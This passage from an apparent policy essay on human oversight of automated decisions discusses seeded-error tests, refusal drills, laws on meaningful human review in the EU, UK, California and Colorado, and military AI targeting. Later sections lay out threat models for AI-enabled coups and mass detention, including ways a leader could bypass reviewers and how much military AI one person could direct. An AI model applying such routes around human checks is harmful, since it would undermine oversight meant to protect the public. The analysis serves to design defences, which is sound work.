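The selective and random reviewers have the same override rate, but the selective one stops almost five times as many bad cases. The suspicious reviewer stops the most bad cases, but is worse than the selective reviewer at telling them from good ones and rejects 60 per cent of good cases. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the wrong rejections do. It might be acceptable for a lethal strike that can wait, but not for emergency medical treatment.

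Sensitivity can also help an institution choose a remedy. If d′ is low, reviewers can't recognise bad cases and probably need more time, training or evidence. If d′ is high but they still reject very little, they can recognise bad cases but demand a lot of evidence before rejecting one. They may be responding sensibly to how rare bad cases are, or they may fear what happens to people who refuse, which more training would do little to change.

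The d′ measure assumes that the evidence in good and bad cases varies in bell curves of equal width, which may not be true. It also needs enough cases of both kinds. With 60 seeded errors, a catch rate of 40 per cent is consistent with a true rate from about 29 to 53 per cent. A single d′ also combines all kinds of bad cases, so it may not show that a reviewer has a high d′ for clerical mistakes but one near 0 for unlawful orders.

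### Second opinions and appeals

Seeded errors are artificial, so an institution should also have someone other than the original reviewer check a random sample of real cases. The Utah researchers read 231 randomly chosen warrants that judges had approved. They expected most to be justified but found several with very weak grounds. In one, police had found a stolen gun under a car seat and wanted DNA from two suspects, but the affidavit did not explain what the DNA would show.

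They also read 40 of the warrants that judges had approved within a minute. One, which a judge approved in 39 seconds, authorised police to seize "[a] rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector" without saying whose it was. They could find this mistake just by reading the warrant. It probably did no harm, but in theory police could have used the warrant to take any phone that matched the description.

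These readings show that bad warrants got through, but not what share of bad applications the judges caught. To measure that share, second readers would also have to review refused applications, without knowing what the first judge had decided. Suppose a judge refuses 60 of 1,000 applications, and second readers agree that 45 of those were bad but find that 47 of the 940 approved applications were bad too. The judge then caught 45 of the 92 bad applications, or 49 per cent, and refused 15 of the 908 good ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.1.

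This calculation assumes the second readers are correct, but probable cause is a loose standard on which competent lawyers disagree. Having two or three people read each case would show how much they disagree. The readers also need evidence beyond the affidavit, or they may repeat the first judge's mistake. In 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, killed Breonna Taylor. According to de Figueiredo and his co-authors, later investigations found that officers had lied under oath to get the warrant for her home. A second judge with the same false affidavit might well have approved the warrant too.

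The researchers suggest random audits, in which a second judge reviews everything a colleague decides in an hour. Research on auditing finds that people put in more effort when they expect someone to check their work. That is a reason to hold audits, but it also means that if judges know which hour is being audited, their work in that hour will look better than usual.

Appeals provide second opinions without a special programme, but the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose an insurer rejects 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly, and 50 of the patients appeal. If patients with the strongest cases are the most likely to appeal, 40 of the 50 might win. If whether patients appeal depends only on whether they can afford a lawyer, about 10 would win. The reversal rate would be 80 per cent in the first case and 20 per cent in the second, even though the insurer made the same number of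 mistakes.

Warrants are even harder to judge this way. A defendant can ask a court to exclude evidence from an unlawful search, but if police search someone's home and find nothing, there is usually no trial at which that person can challenge the search. When police get data from a phone company, the target may never learn of the search. Courts can also admit evidence obtained under an invalid warrant if the police relied on the warrant in good faith.

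De Figueiredo and colleagues cite an older study of 7,500 criminal cases in Illinois, Michigan and Pennsylvania. Defendants tried to exclude physical evidence in fewer than 5 per cent of the cases and succeeded in 0.69 per cent of all cases, or at least one in seven of those where they tried. Neither success rate measures how many searches were unlawful. An institution could better estimate how many of its decisions are wrong by sending the appeal body a random sample of decisions that nobody had appealed.

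Reviewers seldom learn from these results. The researchers found no sign that Utah had a system for telling judges whether the searches they approved had turned up what the officer was looking for. That feedback would help, though a search that finds nothing isn't always an error, since the judge may have had good grounds to approve it.

### Refusal drills

Reviewers can do well on every test described so far even if their refusals would not stop anything. Nobody in charge wants a seeded error to get through, so rejecting one takes no courage. A refusal drill tests what happens after a reviewer rejects something a superior wants.

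The first step is to work out who could get around a reviewer's refusal. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) borrow threat modelling from computer security. They draw a diagram of who sends information and instructions to whom, mark each point where one party has more authority than another, and list what could go wrong there. They focus mainly on attackers such as criminals and foreign governments, but they also include managers, who have authority over the reviewers. They note that threats can take away reviewers' control over their own actions. For a refusal drill, the diagram should also show who can reassign a case, change a reviewer's permissions or decide what happens when nobody answers.

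In the simplest drill, a reviewer refuses a realistic but harmless test order. Observers then check whether the action stopped, how long it stayed stopped, and whether a manager could approve the order alone or send it to another reviewer without mentioning the refusal. They should also check whether refusing leads to extra paperwork or a worse posting for the reviewer over the next few months, because colleagues will notice if it does.

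In a second drill, the reviewer does not respond. If the action lapses, the system needs the reviewer's approval to act. If it goes ahead after ten minutes, the reviewer is on the loop rather than in the loop, even if the procedure says otherwise. If a judge in Utah does not respond, no warrant is issued, although police can ask a backup judge and the law allows some searches without a warrant.

In a third drill, a tenth of the reviewers refuse to take part at the same time. Suppose 100 reviewers each handle 50 cases a day and ten of them refuse. If the other 90 can absorb the work, each handles about 56 cases and all 5,000 actions still go ahead. If they are already at their limit, 500 actions have to wait. If a rule suspends every action of that kind once a tenth of reviewers refuse, all 5,000 wait. An ordinary day would not show which of these would happen.

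Drills test rules and software better than they test courage, because people who know an order is fake have nothing to fear from refusing it. An unannounced drill would be more realistic, but staff would receive an unlawful order they believed was real, which could distress them and damage their trust in lawful orders. Regular unannounced drills might make real refusals slightly safer, though, because an officer who refused could say he thought the order was a test.

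The greatest danger is that a leader who planned to abuse the system could use a drill to find out which reviewers refuse, then move them elsewhere before giving the real order. An outside body should therefore run the drills without telling the leadership how individual reviewers responded. It should also check who can change the reviewers' permissions, because a refusal during a drill shows little if the leader can later remove the reviewer's power to refuse.

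## What laws accept as human review

Most laws on human review set requirements for the reviewer, and few require seeded errors or refusal drills. The least demanding laws require only that a person take part in the decision. Others also require that this person understand the system, have the authority to change the outcome or have enough time, and some make the institution prove that the review was real. A company can meet the minimum requirement by paying a clerk to click "approve", but it would then have little evidence that the review was real.

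### The two reviewers at Uber

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. Exceptions include explicit consent. The word "solely" means the right does not apply when a person takes a real part in the decision, so companies have a reason to involve someone.

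Four drivers challenged Uber in court after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said its software looked for signs of fraud, a specialist team then investigated, and two employees had to agree to close an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding in April 2023, according to Fountain Court Chambers, a set of barristers in London. Uber had not shown that the checks by its Kraków team were much more than "a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples of, or figures on, cases in which the team had talked to a driver before deciding whether to close an account permanently.

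Only three of the drivers won on this point. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, and the court thought this made real human involvement plausible enough. An interview gives a reviewer information that the software may lack, but it doesn't show that the employees could have overruled the software or that they ever had.

The two courts heard much the same description of Uber's procedure. The first was satisfied that people took part, while the second wanted evidence of what they had done. EU guidelines, as summarised in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), also require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

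Metikoš, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, criticises another part of the ruling. The court held that people have a right to an explanation only of fully automated decisions. If a person made the final decision, the company need not explain the algorithm, even if the algorithm did most of the work beforehand. Austria's regulator had taken a broader view in 2020. A nominal review does not in principle remove the right to an explanation, but a driver who gets no explanation may never find out that the review was nominal.

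In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates people's credit scores for banks. The bank makes the lending decision, so SCHUFA could argue that it had made no decision itself. The Court held that calculating a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The test is therefore how much the score influenced the result, even if a loan officer signed off on it. The Court did not say how strong the influence must be, so a bank that weighs the score against several other facts can argue that it did not draw strongly on the score.

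Regulators have an easier case when nobody reviewed the decision at all. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some for low ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Uber replied that the suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation.

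A collective claim published by Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software sets the pay for each ride and chooses which driver to offer it to. Having a person review these decisions would hardly be practical, since an employee would have to examine each ride while the passenger waited.

### Qualified reviewers with the power to say no

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and policing.

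Most of Article 14 is about what a person is able to do, including what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. The clause on automation bias may achieve less than its drafters hoped. In the flight-simulator experiment, students who had been taught about this bias still followed 43 per cent of the aid's wrong instructions.

The United Kingdom has relaxed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make most significant decisions by software alone if they inform people and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health records. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful,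 and these could either rule out quick sign-offs or accept them. AI guidance from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says reviewers should weigh the recommendation against other factors and have the authority and competence to go against it.

California's new privacy rules, which apply from January 2027, use a three-part test for human review. According to Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a law firm's summary, a reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the reviewer meets all three requirements, the software has not replaced or "substantially" replaced human decision-making, and the rules on automated decisions don't apply.

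The Cigna doctors who rejected claims in an average of 1.2 seconds would have passed a test of qualifications and formal authority. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, better addresses such cursory reviews by requiring a medical director to review each claim individually before an insurer can deny it as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. A doctor who signed 50 denials without opening a file would clearly break this rule, but it sets no minimum review time, so a doctor who opened every file for ten seconds would be harder to catch.

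### A reviewer who must find supporting evidence

From July 2027, California employers will also have to comply with SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog post that draws on law firms' readings of the bill, the main rule is that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with other information, such as a manager's evaluation, personnel records or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

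Under SB 947, an employer who acted on an output that the reviewer had rejected would break the law, though the employer might still try to find a second reviewer who would corroborate it. At naviHealth, by contrast, a case manager could argue that a patient needed more time, only for a physician to side with the algorithm.

The value of a review depends largely on where the supporting information comes from. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends firing a packer for being slow, and the reviewer confirms it by looking up the packer's speed in the personnel file. If the same software put that figure in the file, the reviewer has only checked the software's recommendation against its own data. The reviewers at Minab may have done the same with an outdated record. Interviewing the packer could reveal that a broken scanner caused the low figure.

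An employer can also argue that it did not rely "primarily" on the software. The packer may find this hard to dispute, because the law requires notice only after the employer has used the system. Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill that would have required advance notice to workers.

Only public officials can enforce SB 947, and penalties are at most $500 per violation. SmarterArticles reports that Amazon fired about 300 full-time staff for inefficiency at its Baltimore warehouse between August 2017 and September 2018. An Amazon lawyer had written that the company's system generated such terminations without input from supervisors, while Amazon said that supervisors could override the system. If a law like SB 947 had applied and each dismissal had counted as one violation, the penalties would have totaled at most about $150,000.

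### Colorado's presumption that a score mattered

Colorado puts more of the burden on the employer. Its SB 26-189 takes effect in January 2027 and covers software that materially influences important decisions, such as those about jobs and loans. According to BCLP's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), the software's output only has to be a more than trivial factor in the result, and the law has no general exemption for decisions that a person reviews. The text published by the Colorado General Assembly does exclude software that only summarises, organises or presents information for a person, unless it produces something like a score or recommendation that influences the outcome.

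The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules in November 2026. Staney (2026) quotes the central one in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. If software ranks, scores or classifies a person, or makes a recommendation about them, and the employer looks at the result before or during the decision, the law presumes that the result influenced the decision.

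The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. The rules list several kinds:

- The person independently analysed substantial information other than the software's output.
- The person had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- The person had the authority to carry out their own review, and the expertise.
- The employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

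In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list, the employer has no such evidence.

The table applies three of these laws to a manager choosing whom to hire. "Covered" means the law's restrictions or duties for automated decisions would apply. The entries are interpretations of the legal tests, since no court has ruled on these examples.

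| How the manager decides | GDPR Article 22 | California privacy rules | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone below a set score without opening their files | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Interviews everyone and also looks at their scores | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Covered unless the employer can prove the review |
| Does the same, but a superior reverses every decision that departs from the score | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |

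The manager in the last row has no working veto, but their interview notes would look just like those of the manager in the row above. A regulator would need the superior's emails or the manager's testimony to tell the two cases apart. Colorado's demand for proof helps only if the regulator also asks what happened after the manager disagreed with the score.

Colorado's list includes time, which California's three-part test does not mention. A manager with one hour to consider a ranked list of 400 applicants has nine seconds for each, and the employer could hardly claim this was enough for an independent analysis.

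Evidence that the employer departed from the score is weaker. Suppose a careless manager departs from it at random in 1 per cent of cases. After 500 decisions, the probability of at least one departure is 99 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99). A single departure is therefore little evidence of genuine review, and employers could easily create one. Still, if there are no departures over thousands of decisions, that should prompt questions.

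The presumption may also encourage employers to hide the score until the manager has recorded a decision, because nobody would then have looked at it "before or during" the decision. Designers have proposed this kind of cognitive forcing function to reduce automation bias. Hiding the score would not help an employer whose software had already filtered the applicants, because filtering also counts as influence, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026).

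If the presumption stands, the employer must explain the software's role to rejected applicants within 30 days. Applicants can then ask for a human review, which the employer must finish within 45 days without AI assistance. This second reviewer does not depend on the software, though the employer still chooses the reviewer. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that the rules also let companies decline such requests in some circumstances.

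Business groups objected while the state was drafting the rules. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that the presumption should be narrower, to match the statute, and complained that the state had not estimated the costs to businesses. The technology industry association CCIA (2026) wanted the opposite presumption, so that the law would not cover general-purpose AI tools where a human "retains full decision authority". It warned that a lower threshold than California's would leave companies with different rules in different states.

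The complaint about different rules is fair, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) also describes the two states' thresholds as vastly different. But full decision authority is a poor test of whether a tool influences decisions, because a clerk who approves every recommendation without review can have that authority too. CCIA's proposal would exempt employers even if their managers never use it.

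Colorado's rules have not yet been applied in a real case. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that the rules still needed a formal opinion from the attorney general and publication before they became final. A court order also bars enforcement until 14 days after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation.

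### Human review as a way out of the rules

At the US Department of Homeland Security, human review can exempt software from stricter rules. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI, which it defined as systems whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) reports that the department decided several tools the policy presumed to be high-impact were not, on the grounds that staff do not fully rely on the output when they decide or act.

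One of these tools is a surveillance tower on the border. Its software scans the landscape, identifies objects that are likely to be people, and alerts border agents. Froude reports that the department does not class the tower as high-impact, on the ground that the AI does no more than alert agents when something it was trained to detect is in view.

This argument has some merit, because an agent who responds to an alert can see whether a person is there and must decide separately whether to stop or arrest anyone. Froude, who works for the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, answers that people can't review an AI's output without being influenced by it. But a neighbour's tip also influences an officer, and few people would call every tip the principal basis of an arrest. Her stronger argument is that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go and whom they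 meet. The agent's judgment comes after that selection and can't replace it.

The safeguards for high-impact AI include an impact assessment, a way for people to appeal and adequate training for the staff involved, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive them. When the department cites human review to keep a tool from being classed as high-impact, it also avoids having to train the reviewers. In Colorado, by contrast, an employer who looks at a score has to prove that the review was independent.

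### "Appropriate" human judgment in war

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is a 2023 directive. Its central requirement, quoted by CNN's Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, is that weapon systems must be designed to let the people in charge of them use "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they decide on force. The directive does not settle what "appropriate" means, and letting people use their judgment is a weaker requirement than making them use it. Because the directive governs weapon design, it's also unclear how far it applies to software like Maven, which recommends targets to people.

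In 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." A Pentagon official told CNN that a human operator had always been in the loop when the military used autonomous capabilities. Both statements could be true even if every approval were nominal, because they only cover who approves a strike. The dispute over Lavender and Minab is about what the approval involved.

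The law of armed conflict requires more, because it makes commanders responsible for doing what is feasible to limit civilian deaths, whatever technology they use. Gary Corn, a former senior military lawyer, told CNN that investigators of the Minab strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI involved. That question covers the quality of a review, but investigators can ask it only after the strike, and in this case the Pentagon investigates itself.

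The directive's word "appropriate" is hard to interpret when a system operates at high speed. General Michael Kurilla, former head of US Central Command, said the command had built a system able to strike more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. If one commander working around the clock approved 1,000 targets a day, each would get about 86 seconds. Many officers can share the work, but the directive's wording gives no way to tell how many would be enough.

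Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This is a warning rather than a measurement, but it sensibly puts the burden of proof on militaries. A military that cites its officers' approvals as evidence of control should also be able to say how many bad targets those officers stop.

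### Two objections to oversight requirements

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, argues that requirements for human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that the evidence suggests people cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. The department makes this kind of argument about its border tower.

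Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed human oversight works, before adopting one. The public or its representatives would then review the plan. Under this approach, Poland's government would have had to defend its profiling of the unemployed before job centres started using it, rather than years later in the Constitutional Court.

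One could reply that Green's evidence counts only against badly designed review. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants rejected wrong advice about twice as often when they had rewards and feedback. Cox, the former military lawyer, said his concerns had prevented several strikes. If an agency will use an algorithm anyway, removing the human reviewers could let through errors that even a weak check would have caught.

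Approval in advance can also legitimise a bad system. A legislature might endorse an algorithm based on a favourable pilot study, and officials could cite that vote for years while the software and the workload changed. Green's proposal would therefore work better with repeated tests. It would also be hard to apply to military targeting, where the public cannot see the evidence. But these objections don't justify a law that requires only a signature, which is what Green criticises most.

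Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, argues that when a complex system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even if that person had little control. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this because the operator protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the impact of a crash. SmarterArticles applies the idea to SB 947, whose reviewers could be treated in law as having made decisions that somebody else made when setting a threshold.

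The Pentagon's position carries the same risk. One of its officials told CNN that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with "the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself". Including the chain of command matters because commanders can change workload and procedures. An investigation that stopped at the operator would not address either.

There are still reasons to hold reviewers responsible. Pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more often, although the experiment could not show which caused which. Software cannot be punished, and some reviewers are careless. But the person closest to the decision does not always bear the consequences. The law can hold the company responsible instead. Uber paid the fine in its case, not the staff in Kraków, and Colorado's duties fall on the employer. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended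 reprimanding the tactical director, but Central Command announced no disciplinary action.

### Laws that protect refusal

The AI Act comes closest to requiring review by several independent people. When software identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face on a street camera, the organisation may not act on the match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this rule where they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, the areas where a wrong match is most likely to lead to an arrest.

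The rule does not require the two people to use different evidence. Both might compare the same blurred photograph with the same passport picture, and the Act's introductory text suggests it could be enough for the system to log their separate checks. In the imagined police ministry, two careful officers with a good photograph would probably save the baker, but they would also confirm the newspaper editor's identity and let her arrest go ahead.

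SB 947 has a similar limit. It gives force to a reviewer's finding that an output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, but an employer may have accurate data about a worker it wants to fire for organising a union. The Act separately bans employers from using automated systems to predict and punish workers' use of their legal rights. That ban applies even if the reviewer is afraid to object, but enforcing it requires an official to discover the violation and bring a case.

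None of these rules on automated decisions clearly stops an institution from reassigning a reviewer who refuses too often, so reviewers have to rely on older, more general laws for protection. California's Labor Code, for example, forbids employers from retaliating against employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law. An insurance reviewer there who refused to sign an unlawful denial could use it, but would probably have to lose the job before suing.

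American soldiers must obey only lawful orders, but military courts presume that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys one bears the risk that it was lawful. The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. An officer who recognised the Minab building as a school could have relied on that exception, but one who only suspected that the record was out of date would have had much less protection, and would have had to decide before anyone could check.

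## Choosing which functions to keep dependent on many people

Laws on automated decisions do little to protect a reviewer who refuses to approve one, so requiring officials' signatures isn't enough to make them a check on power. A country also can't make everything the state does depend on hundreds of people. A tax office that needed three careful approvals for every refund would never clear its backlog. Someone has to decide which functions are dangerous enough to justify the extra staff and delay, and whether the people involved could actually stop them.

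### Four questions to ask about a function

1. Which act must people be able to stop?
2. Who has to carry out the act, and not only sign for it?
3. Can those people do their part properly at the required pace?
4. How quickly could a superior replace anyone who refused?

The act should be a specific event, such as an officer locking a cell or a payroll office stopping someone's salary. "Use of the detention system" is too vague, because officials could object to it for years while the arrests continued. At Minab the act was the missile launch, and the analyst who had noticed the changes to the site seven years earlier had no part in the launch.

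The second question matters because a colleague can easily supply a missing signature, whereas the Soviet plotters of 1991 could not easily replace the Alpha unit.

The required pace should be the highest a leader could impose, because a leader can easily overwhelm reviewers by raising the number of cases, without dismissing any of them.

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, Claude's developer, shows why replacement can take time. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens, and on 27 February 2026 the Pentagon rejected those limits. Hegseth ordered that Anthropic be labelled a "supply chain risk" and swiftly signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The air war against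 Iran began on 28 February, and War on the Rocks reports that the Maven targeting system ran on Claude during that war. The Pentagon had apparently found a new supplier before it could stop using Claude. The fourth question therefore requires estimating both how long it takes to find a replacement and how long before the replacement can do the work.

If the answers show that a check is nominal, an institution has four choices. It can cap the volume so that reviewers have time for each case. It can give people part of the work, for example by requiring an officer to interview a suspect and write the grounds for an arrest before any order exists. It can require several independent approvals and make inaction the default, so that a case nobody has examined lapses. Or it can stop counting the people as a safeguard and rely on something else, which is better than recording approvals that give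 false reassurance. The institution can then use seeded errors and refusal drills to test whether the choice has worked.

### A thousand detention orders a day

Suppose that each day a government's software proposes 1,000 detention orders and each reviewer can read carefully for six hours. The number of reviewers the government needs depends on the review rule.

| Reviews per order | Time per review | Hours of work a day | Reviewers needed |
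|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 minutes | 83 | 14 |
| 1 | 30 minutes | 500 | 84 |
| 3 | 30 minutes | 1,500 | 250 |

Under the strictest of these rules, a minister who wants to jail opponents needs 250 people to cooperate every day. The 20-second rule reduces that to one willing person, even if the ministry employs hundreds of others who would all refuse.

Suppose the ministry has 400 trained reviewers, and the minister wants to unlawfully detain 1,000 opponents a day. Forty of the reviewers would approve the orders and 360 would refuse. If each order needs one 20-second review, any one of the 40 can approve all 1,000 in one shift. If each order needs three half-hour reviews, the 40 can complete 480 reviews a day, enough for 160 orders. The slower rule prevents 840 detentions a day, but 160 opponents are still jailed because the minister can send every file to the same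 40 people.

Assigning reviewers at random and treating any refusal as final would also prevent almost all of those unlawful orders. The chance that three randomly chosen reviewers all belong to the tenth who are willing to approve such orders is about 0.1³, or one in 1,000, so roughly one unlawful order a day would go through. Allowing less time for each review reduces the number of people the minister needs, but random assignment still prevents the minister from choosing them.

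Detention requires arresting officers and guards as well as reviewers. If an arrest takes four officers two hours, 1,000 arrests a day require more than 1,300 officers. If each detainee stays for 30 days, the government will soon be holding 30,000 people, and with one guard on duty for every 20 detainees, it needs 1,500 guards at any hour. The minister can't replace their work with a signature. As long as these officers and guards are human, they may be a bigger obstacle to the minister than the reviewers, though they know less about why each person was detained.

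### Force against a country's own population

An armed unit can move against civilians only if its soldiers carry out the order. In December 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders after the president declared martial law. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says these refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Soldiers ordered to move against a crowd also usually have hours to decide, as Alpha did, while a Patriot crew may have seconds. Human refusal is therefore a practical safeguard as long as soldiers, not autonomous weapons, carry out such orders.

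Forethought proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials or need approval from several senior officials, and judges could possibly have a veto. The limit on how much military AI one person directs has to be low, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

Suppose an army has 10,000 autonomous vehicles and 1,000 would be enough to seize the capital. A general who directs 1,000 needs nobody else. If the army caps each commander at 50 vehicles, the general must recruit 20 of the 200 commanders. That is a large improvement, since any of the 20 could expose the plot. But 20 is only a tenth of the commanders, and the other 180 cannot stop the coup just by staying out of it.

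Rules that block an action until someone approves it address this weakness. If vehicles can't operate inside the country until an official outside the unit agrees, an official who is frightened or undecided keeps them in the depot by doing nothing. Forethought also suggests "geofencing", which means building limits into a weapon on where it will work. Whoever can lift those limits would have the power that the rule was supposed to divide, so lifting them should require several people too.

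A safer choice is to keep human crews for any armed operation against the population, and to ban autonomous weapons from such operations by law. An army would lose little by this, since it rarely needs machine speed against its own citizens. The ban would have to exempt defences against incoming missiles, which also operate over home territory.

The Pentagon could withdraw its directive on autonomous weapons at any time. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would make parts of the directive harder to remove. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), autonomous weapons would need human supervision, a way to intervene or shut them down, and records of how they selected targets. The draft would forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. In the same draft, the committee urges the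 Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Most of these provisions would help an operator stop a machine that goes wrong, but a commander who wanted to use a working machine unlawfully could leave the controls unused. The draft is also less specific about domestic surveillance than rival bills, and it was not yet law in mid-November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the future of the wider defence bill as uncertain.

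The Pentagon is organising its autonomous forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the memo came two months after Hegseth proposed the command. The Senate draft also calls for a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with duties that include training and doctrine. A single command could make training more consistent, but if it also directed the weapons, a plotter might need the cooperation of fewer commanders.

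### Mass detention

Police and guards can refuse to detain people, but many of them will never see an order that looks unlawful. An officer who arrests one person a day can't tell that the ministry is arresting everyone who signed a petition. Reviewers who see many files might notice the pattern, which is a reason to have both officers and reviewers.

The biggest change AI brings to this function may be in volume. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they can't fully use because they lack staff, and that cheap AI labour would let a leader use them selectively against opponents. *Superintelligence and Law (2026)* also warns that automated enforcement could give unprecedented legal power to whoever controls the AI agents. For example, a law against minor errors on tax forms may do little harm while inspectors can pursue only 500 people a year. If software can prepare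 a case against every critic of the government who ever made such an error, the same law becomes a means of mass detention, even though each order might be lawful when a reviewer reads it alone.

A legal cap on volume would preserve a limit that staff shortages used to impose. If the ministry in the example had only 50 reviewers and needed three half-hour reviews per order, it could detain at most 200 people a day. Parliament could write that number into law and require a vote to raise it. The cap wouldn't stop a minister from filling all 200 places with opponents, so reviewers would also need to see how the software chose the cases and whom it left out.

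Every order should also expire unless independent reviewers approve it in time. People who want to keep someone locked up would then have to do the extra work, whereas the change to ICE's software gave that work to officers who wanted to release someone.

### Mass dismissal of officials

Dismissing officials takes hardly any labour. A few people in a personnel office can send 10,000 notices in an afternoon and close the recipients' accounts. If they refuse, a minister can find someone else to do it, so the people who carry out a dismissal are a weak check.

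Dismissing officials can weaken the checks on every other function. The Pentagon, for example, cut its civilian-harm teams before the Minab strike. A leader who can dismiss detention reviewers doesn't need to override them. Dismissals also used to hurt the leader, because the government stopped working until somebody trained the replacements. If AI could do the officials' jobs, dismissing them would hurt the leader much less.

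No emergency requires a government to dismiss thousands of people in a day, so the review can be slow. If a panel of three hears each of 10,000 cases for two hours, the hearings take 60,000 person-hours. One hundred panel members working six hours a day would need 100 working days. Meanwhile, the officials would keep their jobs and access, and journalists, courts and parliament would have months to react.

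This would unreasonably burden an elected government that wants to shrink the civil service for ordinary reasons. A better rule might let ministers dismiss a limited number of people each year without hearings, and require parliament's consent for more. Officials who review arrests, run elections or audit the government would need stronger protection, and the minister they check should not appoint the panel that hears their cases.

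### Where human review is a weak choice

Human review is weakest when an opponent forces decisions within minutes. In cyber defence, an industry tracker called the Zero Day Clock measures the average time between the announcement of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. That time fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. If five engineers divide 200 proposed repairs among themselves and spend half an hour on each, the review takes 20 hours, during which attackers can use any flaw still in the queue. People can instead decide in advance which repairs the software may install by itself, and require it to keep a way to undo each one.

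Review also does little to restrain surveillance. A program can compare millions of phone records without needing workers who could refuse to do it. Requiring an official to approve each comparison would be absurd, and a single approval for the whole program would leave almost everything to the software. Limits on which data the government may hold or buy would be more useful, because they apply before the analysis begins.

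### Faster adversaries

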